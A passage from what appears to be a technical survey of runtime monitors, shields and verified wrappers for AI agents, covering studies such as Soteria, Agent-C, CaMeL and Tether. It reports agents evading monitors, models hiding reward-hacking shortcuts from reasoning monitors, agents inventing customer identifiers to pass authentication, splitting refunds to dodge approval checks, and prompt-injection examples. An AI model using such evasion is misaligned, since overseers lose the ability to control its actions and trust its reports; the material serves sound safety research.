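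Ray then compared results with and without a monitor on each of a separate set of 389 tasks. The strict monitor prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present. The lighter monitor prevented 29, and 22 others succeeded only when it was present. Ray attributes the new attacks to blocked agents taking a different path, which can lead them into another attack. The agent's results also varied slightly between repeated runs, so chance may account for some of the new attacks.

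*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reviews a study of agents handling customer transactions that found a larger effect of this kind. Monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. According to the survey, this finding rests on a single study and needs replication.

Ray proves that scores from fixed lists, together with records of unmonitored runs, cannot in general predict how a monitored agent will behave. The proof compares two agents that behave identically when nobody blocks them, so records of unmonitored runs cannot distinguish them. Each proposes one action that is a violation half the time, then a second that is always harmless. The judge gives every action the same score, and the company will accept no violations, so the monitor has to block the first action. After a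 block, one agent proposes only harmless actions, so the monitor can let it continue, but the other proposes a violation half the time, so the monitor has to block it again. The monitor therefore blocks an average of 0.5 harmless actions per run for the first agent and 1 for the second.

This also weakens the conformal certificate. If blocking leads the agent to new kinds of violation, the calibration examples no longer represent what the monitor will face. The company could collect new examples with the monitor switched on, but changing the threshold in response may change the agent's behaviour again. The method also assumes that a stricter setting never increases the loss. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that without this assumption the real risk can be close to its maximum, whatever the target. The assumption is safe when a company scores a fixed list, but it can fail when a stricter monitor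 drives an agent to a worse alternative.

If engineers know how the agent responds to being blocked, they can calculate the best monitor. In one of Ray's examples, a blocked agent gets a second try. Its second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the first had a high score, and 2% of the time if the first had a low score. The company accepts a 5% risk of a violation per run. To meet that limit, a monitor that remembers the first score has to block an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per run. A monitor that uses only the current score and whether it is the first or second try has to block 0.86, and one with a fixed threshold 1.14. These calculations need the probability of each response to being blocked, which Ray specified for the example but did not estimate for the AgentDojo agent.

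### Training against a judge

Companies can also use a judge during training, by penalising an agent whenever the judge flags a violation. This may produce an agent that breaks the rule less often, or one that breaks it in ways the judge misses. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that the incentives can favour the second outcome. Suppose breaking a rule earns an agent 10 extra points, the penalty is 40 points, and the judge catches 20% of violations. The expected penalty is 8 points, so the agent gains an average of 2 points per violation. If the judge improves to 30%, the expected penalty rises to 12 points and the agent loses an average of 2 points per violation. But the agent still gains on average from any kind of violation that the judge catches less than a quarter of the time, so training can steer it towards those violations.

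Baum concludes that improving the judge helps but does not remove the incentive to evade it, and that more training can make an agent less safe by making it better at evasion. This argument concerns what the reward favours, and whether training finds violations that the judge misses is an empirical question.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone monitoring only that. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) quotes these figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

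Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26% during the run. In a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the pressure on its reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

Weakening the penalty involves a tradeoff. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares penalties of different strengths and a gentler method that drops flagged runs from the training data. Models took fewer shortcuts when the judge had more influence on the reward. But if the penalty outweighs the rest of the reward, the model may mainly learn to evade the judge. Some judges were probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Stronger penalties were also associated with changes in the activity that these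 probes relied on.

*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which some training settings produced honest models and others produced models that hid their shortcuts, so evasion is not inevitable. The judge's score can fall to almost zero in both cases, so engineers need another measure of behaviour to tell which kind of model they have.

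Training against a judge also invalidates any certificate based on that judge's earlier scores. The violations that remain are disproportionately ones the judge misses, so the old calibration examples no longer represent them. The company has to find new violations without relying on the same judge, for example by having people inspect a random sample of the agent's actions, and then calibrate again. It can also use a second judge only for monitoring, never for training. Training then doesn't directly reward the agent for evading the second judge, but if both judges miss the same kinds of violations, the agent may learn to evade both.

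## Shields computed from a model of the environment

A monitor that checks one step at a time can let an agent promise a refund that the daily cap will later block. A shield is a monitor that uses a model of the environment to work out in advance which actions lead to such conflicts, so it would block the promise.

Roderick Bloem and others introduced shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which respond continually to inputs. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied them to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018).

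### From a model to a set of permitted actions

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the construction step by step. The engineer supplies a Markov decision process, a safety property such as "never fall", and a limit on the probability of breaking it. Software then computes the risk of every action in every state, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. For an action a in state s,

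risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × r(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and r(s′) is the lowest risk the agent can achieve from there. The permitted set for a state contains every action whose risk is within the limit.

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a door by taking three steps along a ledge or by going through a longer, safe corridor. On the ledge it can only move forward, and it has a 1% chance of slipping off at each step. The shield calculates the risk of a fall starting from the last step, where it is 1%. The risk over the last two steps is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.99%, and over all three it is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0199, or about 3.0%. With a limit of 5%, the shield permits both routes. With a limit of 2%, it blocks the first step onto the ledge, although a monitor that checked only that step would calculate a risk of just 1%.

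If the true chance of slipping is 3% per step, the risk of crossing the ledge is 1 − 0.97³, or 8.7%. The shield still permits the crossing because the risk computed from the model is 3.0%. The proof is still correct for the model, but its guarantee no longer applies to the robot.

Some applications cannot accept any risk, or have no data from which to estimate one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) explains how to build a shield for these cases by treating the environment as an opponent. The software starts with the states that break the rule. It adds every state from which the opponent can force the agent into one of them, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield then permits only actions that keep the agent out of these states. Such a shield is sound and transparent, but it would ban the ledge completely, because a slip is possible.

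In one of their demonstrations, a drone delivers a package while wind sometimes blows it off course. With a limit of zero, it learned to fly all the way around a building. With limits of 3% and 5% over the next 20 steps, it flew between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than it did without a shield. It also learned faster and scored higher with these two limits than with a zero limit or no shield.

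A pre-shield gives the policy a set of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the policy choose any action and replaces a forbidden choice with a permitted one, such as braking. Because a post-shield can substitute actions, it can enforce some duties that a gate cannot. If a request needs an answer within five steps and four have passed, answering is the only permitted action left, and the shield carries it out. For a duty without a deadline, a shield can keep compliance possible. For example, it can stop a drone from draining its battery before it reaches its destination, though the drone may still circle until the shield sends it there.

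Like other monitors, a shield works with any policy, so it can protect an agent that is still learning. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's tests, an agent without a shield learned to score reasonably well but kept slipping into lava throughout training, while agents with shields rarely slipped in.

### Limiting the risk of a whole run

Most probabilistic shields consider only the current state, so they ignore the risks an agent has already taken. If the robot crosses the ledge 20 times, it takes 60 risky steps, and its chance of falling at some point is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. The shield permits every crossing because each one has a risk of 3.0%. Koenighofer and colleagues accept this weakness, pointing out that a shield that counted past risks would be harder to compute and would restrict an agent because of dangers it has already escaped.

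*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can avoid the problem without a drawback. In its example, a coin toss sends a robot to the north or south entrance of a building. Each entrance has a safe route and a shortcut with a 10% risk of a fall, and the overall risk must not exceed 5%. A policy that takes the shortcut at only one entrance, whether north or south, has an overall risk of 5%, but a policy that takes it at both has a risk of 10%.

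When the robot reaches the north entrance and heads for the shortcut, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done at the south entrance. Permitting both shortcuts allows the 10% policy, while blocking either one interferes with a policy that meets the limit. Heck and colleagues show that such cases exist for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. The limit applies to all possible runs together, but the shield observes only one, which is the same difficulty monitors have with hyperproperties.

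A pessimistic shield is computed using worst-case assumptions about the runs it cannot observe. It is safe, but in Heck and colleagues' experiments it permitted no more than a shield that allows only the safest actions. They therefore also build shields from records of an agent's choices, adding each recorded choice only if the shield remains safe. Such a shield would permit whichever shortcut came first in the records and block the other. These shields keep the overall risk within the limit and permit much more than pessimistic shields, but they may need many records.

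Another solution is to have the agent commit in advance to how it will distribute risk. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) give the agent a risk budget, which it must divide among the states it might reach next. Before the coin toss, the robot could assign 10% to the north entrance and nothing to the south, which averages 5%. The shield then has the information it lacked in the coin-toss example. It can accept any safe policy, provided the agent sets its budgets to match.

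### When nobody knows the probabilities

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues designed their shield for environments whose probabilities are unknown. They estimate each probability from samples, put a confidence interval around it, and compute the shield from the worst values in the intervals.

Suppose engineers record 1,000 steps on the ledge and see 10 slips. Their best estimate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.48% to 1.83%. At the upper end, crossing has a risk of 5.4%, so a shield with a 5% limit blocks the ledge. If they see 100 slips in 10,000 steps, the upper end falls to about 1.2% and the risk to 3.6%, so the shield permits crossing. The extra data make the shield less restrictive even though the estimate is still 1%.

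The experiments covered two versions each of three simulated environments, one of them a Pac-Man game. They used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state, with the overall confidence set at 95%. The method's shields met the required safety level. Shields that used only the best estimates often failed to meet it when samples were few, although the agents often scored well. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide for any shield to meet the limit. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, so the experiments could have missed small breaches, and the theorem is stronger evidence.

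The interval that the theorem relies on has a 5% chance of being wrong. The theorem also assumes that the samples come from the environment in which the agent will act. The samples in these tests came from a simulator, so the guarantee would apply to a physical robot only if the simulator's probabilities were correct.

An agent without a simulator has to learn the probabilities while it acts. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that engineers know which moves are possible but not how likely each outcome is. Their software updates its estimates and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. If a cautious shield blocks every unfamiliar action, the agent never gathers the data that would show some of them to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent pick at random from all actions,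 including forbidden ones, in 5% of its steps. The shield guarantees nothing about those steps, but they helped the agent find better routes in two of the five environments.

They set the limit at 5% over the next 100 steps and repeated each experiment 100 times. Under the final policies, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe in an aircraft task, 4.5%, 3.6% and 3.9% in three others, and 0.0% in the fifth. In the aircraft task, the shield usually found no action within the limit, so it allowed the actions it rated least risky. The agent had settled early on an imperfect route, and the shield kept it there because it rated less explored routes as more dangerous.

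The number of steps a shield looks ahead can matter just as much. The table shows Brorholt and colleagues' results for two environments. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. In "gravity", it collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in.

| Steps ahead | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
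|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

At the crossroads, a shield with a 75-step horizon still permitted the risky road. Somebody has to choose the horizon, and any harm that arises after it does not count towards the risk.

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a learned estimate of future harm instead of a model of the environment. Its bound on the expected harm depends on how accurate that estimate is. Engineers who rely on the bound have to establish the accuracy separately, as they do for a learned judge.

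### Filtering actions with a theorem prover

The properties discussed so far concern accidents, which are easy to mark in a model. The normative supervisor enforces norms that people have written down, by removing non-compliant actions before a learned policy chooses. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) tested it on Pac-Man with the "vegan" norm, which forbids eating ghosts.

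The norm is about eating, but the policy chooses whether to move north, south, east or west, or to stop, so further rules link these moves to eating. Moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is edible and is one step away from the square to the north. This rule is deliberately cautious, since the ghost may move elsewhere. At every turn, the supervisor passes the positions and the rules to a theorem prover, which derives the forbidden moves. The policy then picks the remaining move with the highest learned score. The logic allows for exceptions and for duties that arise after a breach, and engineers can change the norms without retraining the agent.

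Neufeld and colleagues took an agent that had learned to eat ghosts for points and had it play 1,000 games with the supervisor and 1,000 without. The supervisor reduced the average number of ghosts eaten per game from 1.74 to 0.043, or about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games. The agent won about 91% of games either way, but its average score fell from 1,608 to 1,210 with the supervisor.

The supervisor's records showed that the remaining violations were unavoidable by the time they happened. Pac-Man could be trapped between two ghosts or in a corner, where every available move counted as eating a ghost. The supervisor checks only the next move, so it had not kept him out of these traps. A shield with a model of how the ghosts move could have kept him out of many of them, or away from the special pellets that make ghosts edible.

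When no move complies, the supervisor scores each move by the number of norms it fulfils minus the number it breaks, and offers the policy the moves with the highest score. Neufeld and colleagues took this idea from a principle that the seventh-century Indian philosopher Kumārila discussed for resolving conflicts between commands in the Vedas. Under this principle, the norm that conflicts with the fewest others takes precedence.

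This rule differs from the aircraft governor's, which compares the most serious concerns first. The supervisor's score weights all norms equally, so an action that breaks one rule against killing ranks above one that breaks two rules about parking. The difference does not matter in vegan Pac-Man, which has only one norm. An application with norms of unequal importance would need a ranking, which the governor's rule could supply.

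### Fairness over a series of decisions

A shield can also enforce a limit on bias. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) places a shield behind a classifier that recommends accepting or rejecting applicants one at a time. The shield receives each applicant's group, the recommendation and the penalty for overruling it, and makes the final decision. After a fixed number of decisions, the gap between the two groups' acceptance rates must be within a limit.

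The calculation runs backwards from the last decision, as in the ledge example, and finds how to stay within the limit while overruling the classifier as little as possible. It needs only four counts, the number of people who have applied from each of the two groups and the number the shield has accepted from each, so a shield for 100 decisions can be computed in about a second. If the forecast of future applicants is wrong, the shield may overrule the classifier more often than necessary, but the limit still holds.

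The guarantee can make a decision depend only on the applicant's sex. Suppose a lender will decide on ten applications and allows a gap of at most 20 percentage points between the approval rates for women and men. After nine decisions, it has approved four of five women and two of four men. If the tenth applicant is a man, the shield has to approve him, because a refusal would leave the rates at 80% and 40%. If the tenth applicant is a woman, it has to refuse her, because an approval would leave them at 83% and 50%. This would break a rule that changing an applicant's sex must never change the decision, so the lender has to choose between the two kinds of fairness.

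Cano and colleagues tested shields on classifiers trained on four datasets, including records of bank customers and criminal defendants. Without a shield, the classifiers exceeded the limit on the gap in acceptance rates between groups in 44% of cases. They exceeded the limit in 65% of cases for a second measure, equal opportunity, which compares only applicants who deserved acceptance. With a shield, every run ended within the limit. When the limit was 10 percentage points, the average loss of accuracy was below 9 points for the first measure but reached about 60 points in the worst case for the second. Equal opportunity also requires finding out later who deserved acceptance, and a lender rarely learns whether a person it refused would have repaid.

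Meeting the limit in each period does not guarantee meeting it overall. Suppose one woman and 99 men apply in the first quarter, and the lender refuses them all. In the second quarter, 99 women and one man apply, and the lender approves them all. Women and men have equal approval rates within each quarter, but over the half-year the lender has approved 99% of the women and 1% of the men.

Cano and colleagues recompute the shield at the start of each period, taking past decisions into account. In tests with ten periods of 50 decisions, these shields met the limit in every run. The proof requires enough applicants from both groups, and for equal opportunity only about half of the runs satisfied that condition. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) requires the limit to hold only with high probability in the short term, and adds long-run guarantees.

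### What the model has to contain

The Pac-Man program supplies the ghosts' exact positions, and a lender can count its own decisions, but a robot has to infer its state from sensors. The engineer has to write a function that maps the sensor readings to a state of the model. Koenighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep an agent out of states marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the robot misreads its position during at most 2% of crossings, its risk on the ledge is at most 3.0% + 2% = 5.0%, which equals the limit. Researchers have built cautious shields for agents that observe only part of the state, but these may block many safe actions.

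The model also has to include everything the constraint depends on. Pranger and Könighofer's software stores every state explicitly and so handles only small models, although Koenighofer and colleagues report that other methods can handle billions of states. Engineers keep models small by leaving out what is irrelevant to safety. For collisions, a drone's position, the wind and the obstacles may be enough. For privacy, the model would also need to include whom the drone is filming and whether they object. For the agent that answers complaints, the model would need the probabilities of customers' different reactions to its letters, which nobody knows.

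If every action exceeds the risk limit, a shield would have to block them all. Pranger and Könighofer's shields instead allow the action with the lowest risk, much as the normative supervisor picks the lesser evil. This is usually sensible, but the original limit no longer holds, and the lowest risk may be 6% or 90%. Wrong estimates or an unexpected push can put an agent in such a state even if the shield has worked correctly until then.

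The basic construction also requires computing a risk for each action in each state, which is impossible when the actions are 10⁹⁴⁰ possible letters. Engineers could group the letters into a few categories, such as "promises a refund" and "asks for more information", and compute a risk for each category. But a learned classifier would have to assign each letter to its category, and the shield's guarantee would depend on the classifier's accuracy. Movements are easier to handle because a few inequalities can describe infinitely many of them, as with the delivery robot's steering angles.

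### Robots that generate their movements

Vision-language-action models are generative policies that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", into robot movements. Nobody can list every possible movement, but a safety layer between the model and the motors can limit them.

Suppose a robot arm reacts within t seconds and can slow down by b metres per second every second. If it moves at speed v towards a person d metres away, it can stop in time if

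v × t + v² / (2b) ≤ d.

With t = 0.1 and b = 2, an arm moving at 1 metre per second needs 0.35 metres to stop. The layer can compute the highest safe speed for the current distance and slow any faster movement to that speed, whatever the network has generated. A proof about the layer then covers every instruction and every version of the model. The proof assumes that the sensors measure the distance correctly, the brakes work and the person stands still. If the person walks towards the arm at 1 metre per second, they cover another 0.6 metres before it stops, so the layer must allow 0.95 metres.

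The guarantee covers distance and speed, not a movement's purpose. A robot can pour bleach into a child's cup, or hide a patient's medicine because someone told it to, while staying slow and well away from everyone. A model of positions and speeds has no state that represents either harm. Engineers could add a rule against pouring bleach into cups, but the layer would then have to detect bleach. For the medicine, it would also need data on whose it is and why someone wants it moved.

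## Verified wrappers around language-model agents

A verified wrapper is a layer between a language model and its tools, much like the one between a robot's neural network and its motors. The model itself remains unverified, but every effect it has on the outside world should pass through code that has been proven to follow a written policy. If an airline's policy forbids cancelling a booking after the flight has left, the wrapper blocks the command whether the model proposed it by mistake, under an attacker's influence or because the customer pleaded for it.

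### One request, step by step

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrapper that checks the agent's plan before any tool runs. In the paper's example, an airline's agent receives the request "Cancel reservation RES123". Among other rules, the airline requires the agent to confirm that the customer has not flown any of the flights, and allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking.

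The model first writes a plan in a small programming language. The plan looks up the reservation, calculates how many hours have passed since the booking, cancels if it has been 24 hours or less, and otherwise declines. Soteria turns the plan and the rules into logical conditions for Dafny, a program verifier. At the step that cancels the reservation, Dafny can assume that the lookup succeeded and that at most 24 hours have passed. Neither fact implies that the agent checked whether any flights had already been flown, so the proof fails and Soteria rejects the plan. The model receives an error message, adds the missing check and submits the plan again. It can retry up to eight times.

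A proof of the corrected plan covers every reservation and every booking time. Dafny can find such a proof because the plan, unlike the model that wrote it, is a short program with explicit rules, like the aircraft's. Dafny also checks that the plan can never get stuck, which would happen, for example, if no branch covered some number of hours.

The model then carries out the plan, but in the standard mode it can deviate. Suppose 26 hours have passed, so the plan leads to a refusal, but the customer pleads and the model proposes the cancellation anyway. A monitor checks each proposed call against the rules and the log of earlier calls, and blocks this one. The model can then consult the plan for the remaining steps.

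The monitor provides most of the protection. On 50 airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini broke the rules 13 times with unverified plans, 10 times with plans checked by Dafny, and 12 times when it also had a library of verified sub-plans. Adding the monitor reduced the number to zero. Some plans never pass verification, and the model does not always follow the ones that do.

A verified plan can include duties that a monitor cannot enforce by blocking actions. For example, one benchmark requires the agent to read each file back after writing it. Soteria rejects any plan that could finish successfully without this step, but the model may still stop partway through an accepted plan.

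### Checking a call as the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which works without a plan and enforces rules about the order of actions, such as "identify the customer before opening an order". Whenever the model writes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the log and, like MENTOR, uses a constraint solver to look for a continuation of the log that could satisfy all the rules. Unless the solver finds one, Agent-C discards the call and has the model try again. With an open model, it can regenerate from the start of the call. Commercial services don't provide the token probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again from the beginning.

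A rule that requires the agent to act later does not block anything at first. If the agent must close every file it opens, it is always allowed to open a file because it could still close it. If the agent then tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C ends the run with an error, and the file stays open. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends without such an error complies with the rules. Their proof covers the algorithm, so it does not rule out bugs in the software that implements it.

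Agent-C, a rule-based monitor, was tested on τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline and has to follow a policy document. On the shop's tasks, the open model Qwen3-32B on its own obeyed the rules in 37.7% of runs, and both obeyed them and completed the task in 25.5%. With Agent-C, the figures were 100% and 53.3%. They were 84.1% and 37.4% with AgentSpec, another rule-based monitor, and 77.1% and 9.6% with DynaGuard, a learned judge.

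Stronger models gained less from Agent-C. Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the shop's rules in 93% of runs without it, and Agent-C raised Sonnet's rate of compliant, completed tasks from 76.5% to 80.5%. Agent-C made more difference when the simulated customer tried to get something forbidden. In 17 such tasks at the shop, Sonnet broke a rule in 13 and achieved the harmful goal in 5 without Agent-C, but did neither in any task with it.

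### Following data from one step to the next

Many attacks on agents hide instructions in the material the agents read. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) addresses this by dividing the work between two models, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Suppose a user wants a report sent to the address in some meeting notes, and an attacker has added the line "also forward the customer list to me". A privileged model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A quarantined model reads the notes and extracts the address, but it cannot call tools or give the privileged model instructions. The attacker's line therefore cannot add a step to the program.

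The attacker could still replace the address in the notes. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it, and the software that runs the program checks these labels before every tool call. If the report is for staff only, the program cannot send it to an outside address, whichever model supplied that address. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the loss of usefulness should shrink as models get better at writing and planning programs.

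*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents, which can run any command on a computer. The text of a command does not show everything it will do, since a single line may start a script that opens files and contacts websites. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records its requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. It keeps the changes and releases the traffic only if the policy allows everything the command did.

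In one example, an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, overwrites the report with a confidential inventory, and then repeats the upload. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because copying the inventory gave the report file a "sensitive" label. The file would have received the same label if the agent had first copied the inventory through any number of temporary files.

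The policy has 24 rules, written in the proof assistant Lean. Sistla and colleagues proved seven general statements about it. One is that data marked secret never reaches the agent, however long the run. A language model can write such proofs because Lean checks every step.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks through Tether, which blocked all 344 attacks in scope and stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Auto Mode, a learned judge in the coding tool Claude Code, caught 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the judge also received Tether's rules, it stopped fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but also caught fewer attacks (89.2%). Sistla and colleagues had refined their policy on benchmark runs, so Tether may do less well on new tasks.

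### What "100% conformance" counts

Agent-C and Soteria both achieved 100% conformance in every test, meaning that no run broke any of the formulas the researchers had written. The monitor blocks every call that would break a formula, so a lower figure would have indicated a bug. The more informative results are how often agents break the formulas without a wrapper and how many tasks they complete with one.

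A run can satisfy the formulas and still break the policy they came from. The shop in τ-bench allows refunds to the original payment method or an existing gift card in the customer's account. Kamath and colleagues' formula accepts the original method or any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card". Unless the refund tool makes its own check, an agent could send the money to somebody else's gift card and still satisfy the formula. A formula can also be stricter than the policy. Customers may identify themselves by email or by name and postcode, but the example formula accepts only email.

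He and colleagues checked Soteria's formulas by hand, clause by clause. This took a few hours for each benchmark and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. While auditing the results, they still found and fixed rules they had encoded wrongly or left out. A company would have to find such mistakes while the agent was serving customers.

### From a policy document to code

Writing formulas by hand is slow, so engineers increasingly have language models do it. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, built a pipeline that turns policy documents into Cedar, a human-readable language for access rules. They tested it on a policy for agents that work with medical records. An earlier team had drafted the policy with GPT-5.2, expanded it to 88 rules and written code by hand for 23 of them.

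In the pipeline, Gemini 3 Pro writes the Cedar rules. Cedar's tools then check the grammar, the names of tools and fields, and whether any rules conflict or have no effect. These checks are exact, but they do not show that a rule matches the document's meaning. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges that, so the proof-like part of the process depends on a learned judge. Engineers can read the result, but the process does not require them to.

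Formalizing a rule can change its meaning substantially. "Retrieve only what's needed" became a ban on requesting more than 50 records at once, so an agent that needs one record can take 50, while an agent with a good reason to read 60 has to split the request. According to a comment in the code, an earlier rule blocked all urgent orders, even when the user had asked for one, which contradicted the document.

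*Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Kamath and colleagues had more success when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote their shop rules. An agent completed exactly as many tasks with these rules as with the handwritten ones, although the generated rules contained superfluous checks. This was a single test on one well-specified policy.

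Mondl and colleagues say that their rules cover more of the medical policy than the handwritten code does, but they give no total. Their appendix divides the policy into 56 clauses and lists rules for 17 of them. The clauses without rules include the entire sections on how the agent presents itself, reasons about patients, conducts conversations and refuses misuse, as well as clauses against helping to re-identify patients and pasting full records into a reply. Mondl and colleagues left these clauses out because they concern what the agent says, and no exact test can determine whether it follows them.

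They then replayed recorded agent runs through the new Cedar rules. The earlier team had counted no unsafe runs among agents with its handwritten safeguards, but the Cedar rules would have blocked 42 of 49 runs by those agents in a set designed to provoke violations. A perfect safety score therefore depends heavily on which rules define a violation.

The Cedar rules blocked 352 of the 358 runs that tried to write to a medical record. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and the user to confirm the entry. These results do not show that the 42 runs were dangerous or that the policy can separate good entries from bad ones. Mondl and colleagues also did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete.

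### Effects outside the wrapper

A proof about a wrapper covers only the effects that pass through it. Tether's proofs cover 11 abstract actions, such as "copy" and "upload". Unproven software translates each command's activity into these actions, and if it misses a copy, the file keeps its old label and the policy allows the upload. Sistla and colleagues had an AI agent attack the system to look for such gaps. The first version let 40% of attacks through, partly because it did not track hard links, which give one file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, no attack succeeded. The theorems about the policy cannot reveal these gaps, because they begin with the translated actions.

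Tether also does not track what happens inside databases or in programs that keep running after a command finishes. A stricter policy can block both, but many coding tasks need them. The guarantee assumes that the translation software, the operating system, the network filter and Lean itself work correctly.

For wrappers around business tools, the weak point is often the tool's description. Soteria's proofs assume that each tool does what its written contract specifies. Soteria's monitor checks the results and stops the run if a result violates the contract, but by then the tool has already acted. Agent-C assumes that nothing else changes the company's data during a check. If a colleague reassigns an order between the check and the refund, the money may go to the wrong person.

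Engineers also have to decide what happens when the wrapper crashes. Mondl and colleagues' system blocks the action. The checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) let it through so that a bug doesn't block harmless actions. With this design, the guarantee holds only while the checks run without errors.

### Speech and other permitted actions

An agent can do harm without calling any tool. It can wrongly tell a customer that they have no right to a refund, or reassure a patient whose symptoms are urgent. Mondl and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can block tool calls but not what the agent says in conversation. Engineers could make the agent send every reply through a tool, so that the wrapper could block it, but a person or a model would still have to decide whether the reply was misleading. Usually this would be a learned judge, which would make some errors.

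Coding agents have the same problem when they write to files they are allowed to change. An agent permitted to edit a program that calculates discounts could deliberately introduce a mistake. Sistla and colleagues call such cases semantic attacks because the file operation is ordinary and only its meaning is harmful. They report that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require judgement about content, and that no formal monitor could handle these runs. The 100% success rate excludes them.

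### Permitted steps that add up to harm

If refunds above £100 need a manager's approval, an agent can avoid the check by issuing two refunds of £60. A limit on the running total prevents this, but only if someone thinks to specify it. A wrapper can enforce rules about combinations of steps only if it keeps a log instead of checking each call separately.

Kekatos and colleagues tested their five rules about approvals on STAC, a collection of 483 attacks built from steps that look harmless one by one. The rules flagged the final, harmful step in 347 of the attacks, or 71.8%. They raised an earlier alarm in only 57. An alarm at the last step is early enough if the wrapper can block that step. But, as in AgentDojo, the rules flagged most of these actions because of their type, so they would also block many harmless actions of the same types.

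Tether handles one important family of combinations well because its labels follow data through any number of copies. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first, whether or not it does. When an agent searches every file in a folder for a word, Tether treats the agent as having read any secret file there and blocks much of what it does afterwards. This caused 17 of the 74 false alarms.

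### False facts in the checks

An exact check can give the wrong result if its input is false. Sah and Sah (2026) found in *The Verifier Tax* that agents on τ-bench often invented user identifiers to get past mandatory authentication. The check could confirm that the agent had supplied an identifier, but not that the customer had given it.

Some other wrappers also rely on what the agent reports. The medical policy allows access to records only for patient care, and the Cedar rule enforces this by reading a "purpose" field that the agent fills in. An agent that looks up a celebrity's diagnosis for another reason can still get access by writing "patient care". For rules that require a customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool that records the customer's approval. An agent that calls this tool without asking the customer still satisfies the formula.

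Attackers can supply false facts too. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that the recipient of a payment must already appear in the record of the run. When an attacker planted a single line containing their own account, the rule missed 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Accepting a recipient only if it came from the lookup that was supposed to provide it stopped the attack without causing more false alarms.

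The general remedy is to read facts from a source that neither the agent nor the customer can write to. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation the policy forbids. Agents without the checks handled this correctly in at most one of 16 runs. With a check that read the booking from the airline's database, they succeeded in all 16. But no database records whether a customer feels pressured or has understood a warning.

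### Whether blocking costs task success

In Sah and Sah's study, monitors blocked most unsafe actions, but agents still rarely completed a task safely. Sah and Sah used two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, which often could not find a permitted alternative after a monitor blocked an action.

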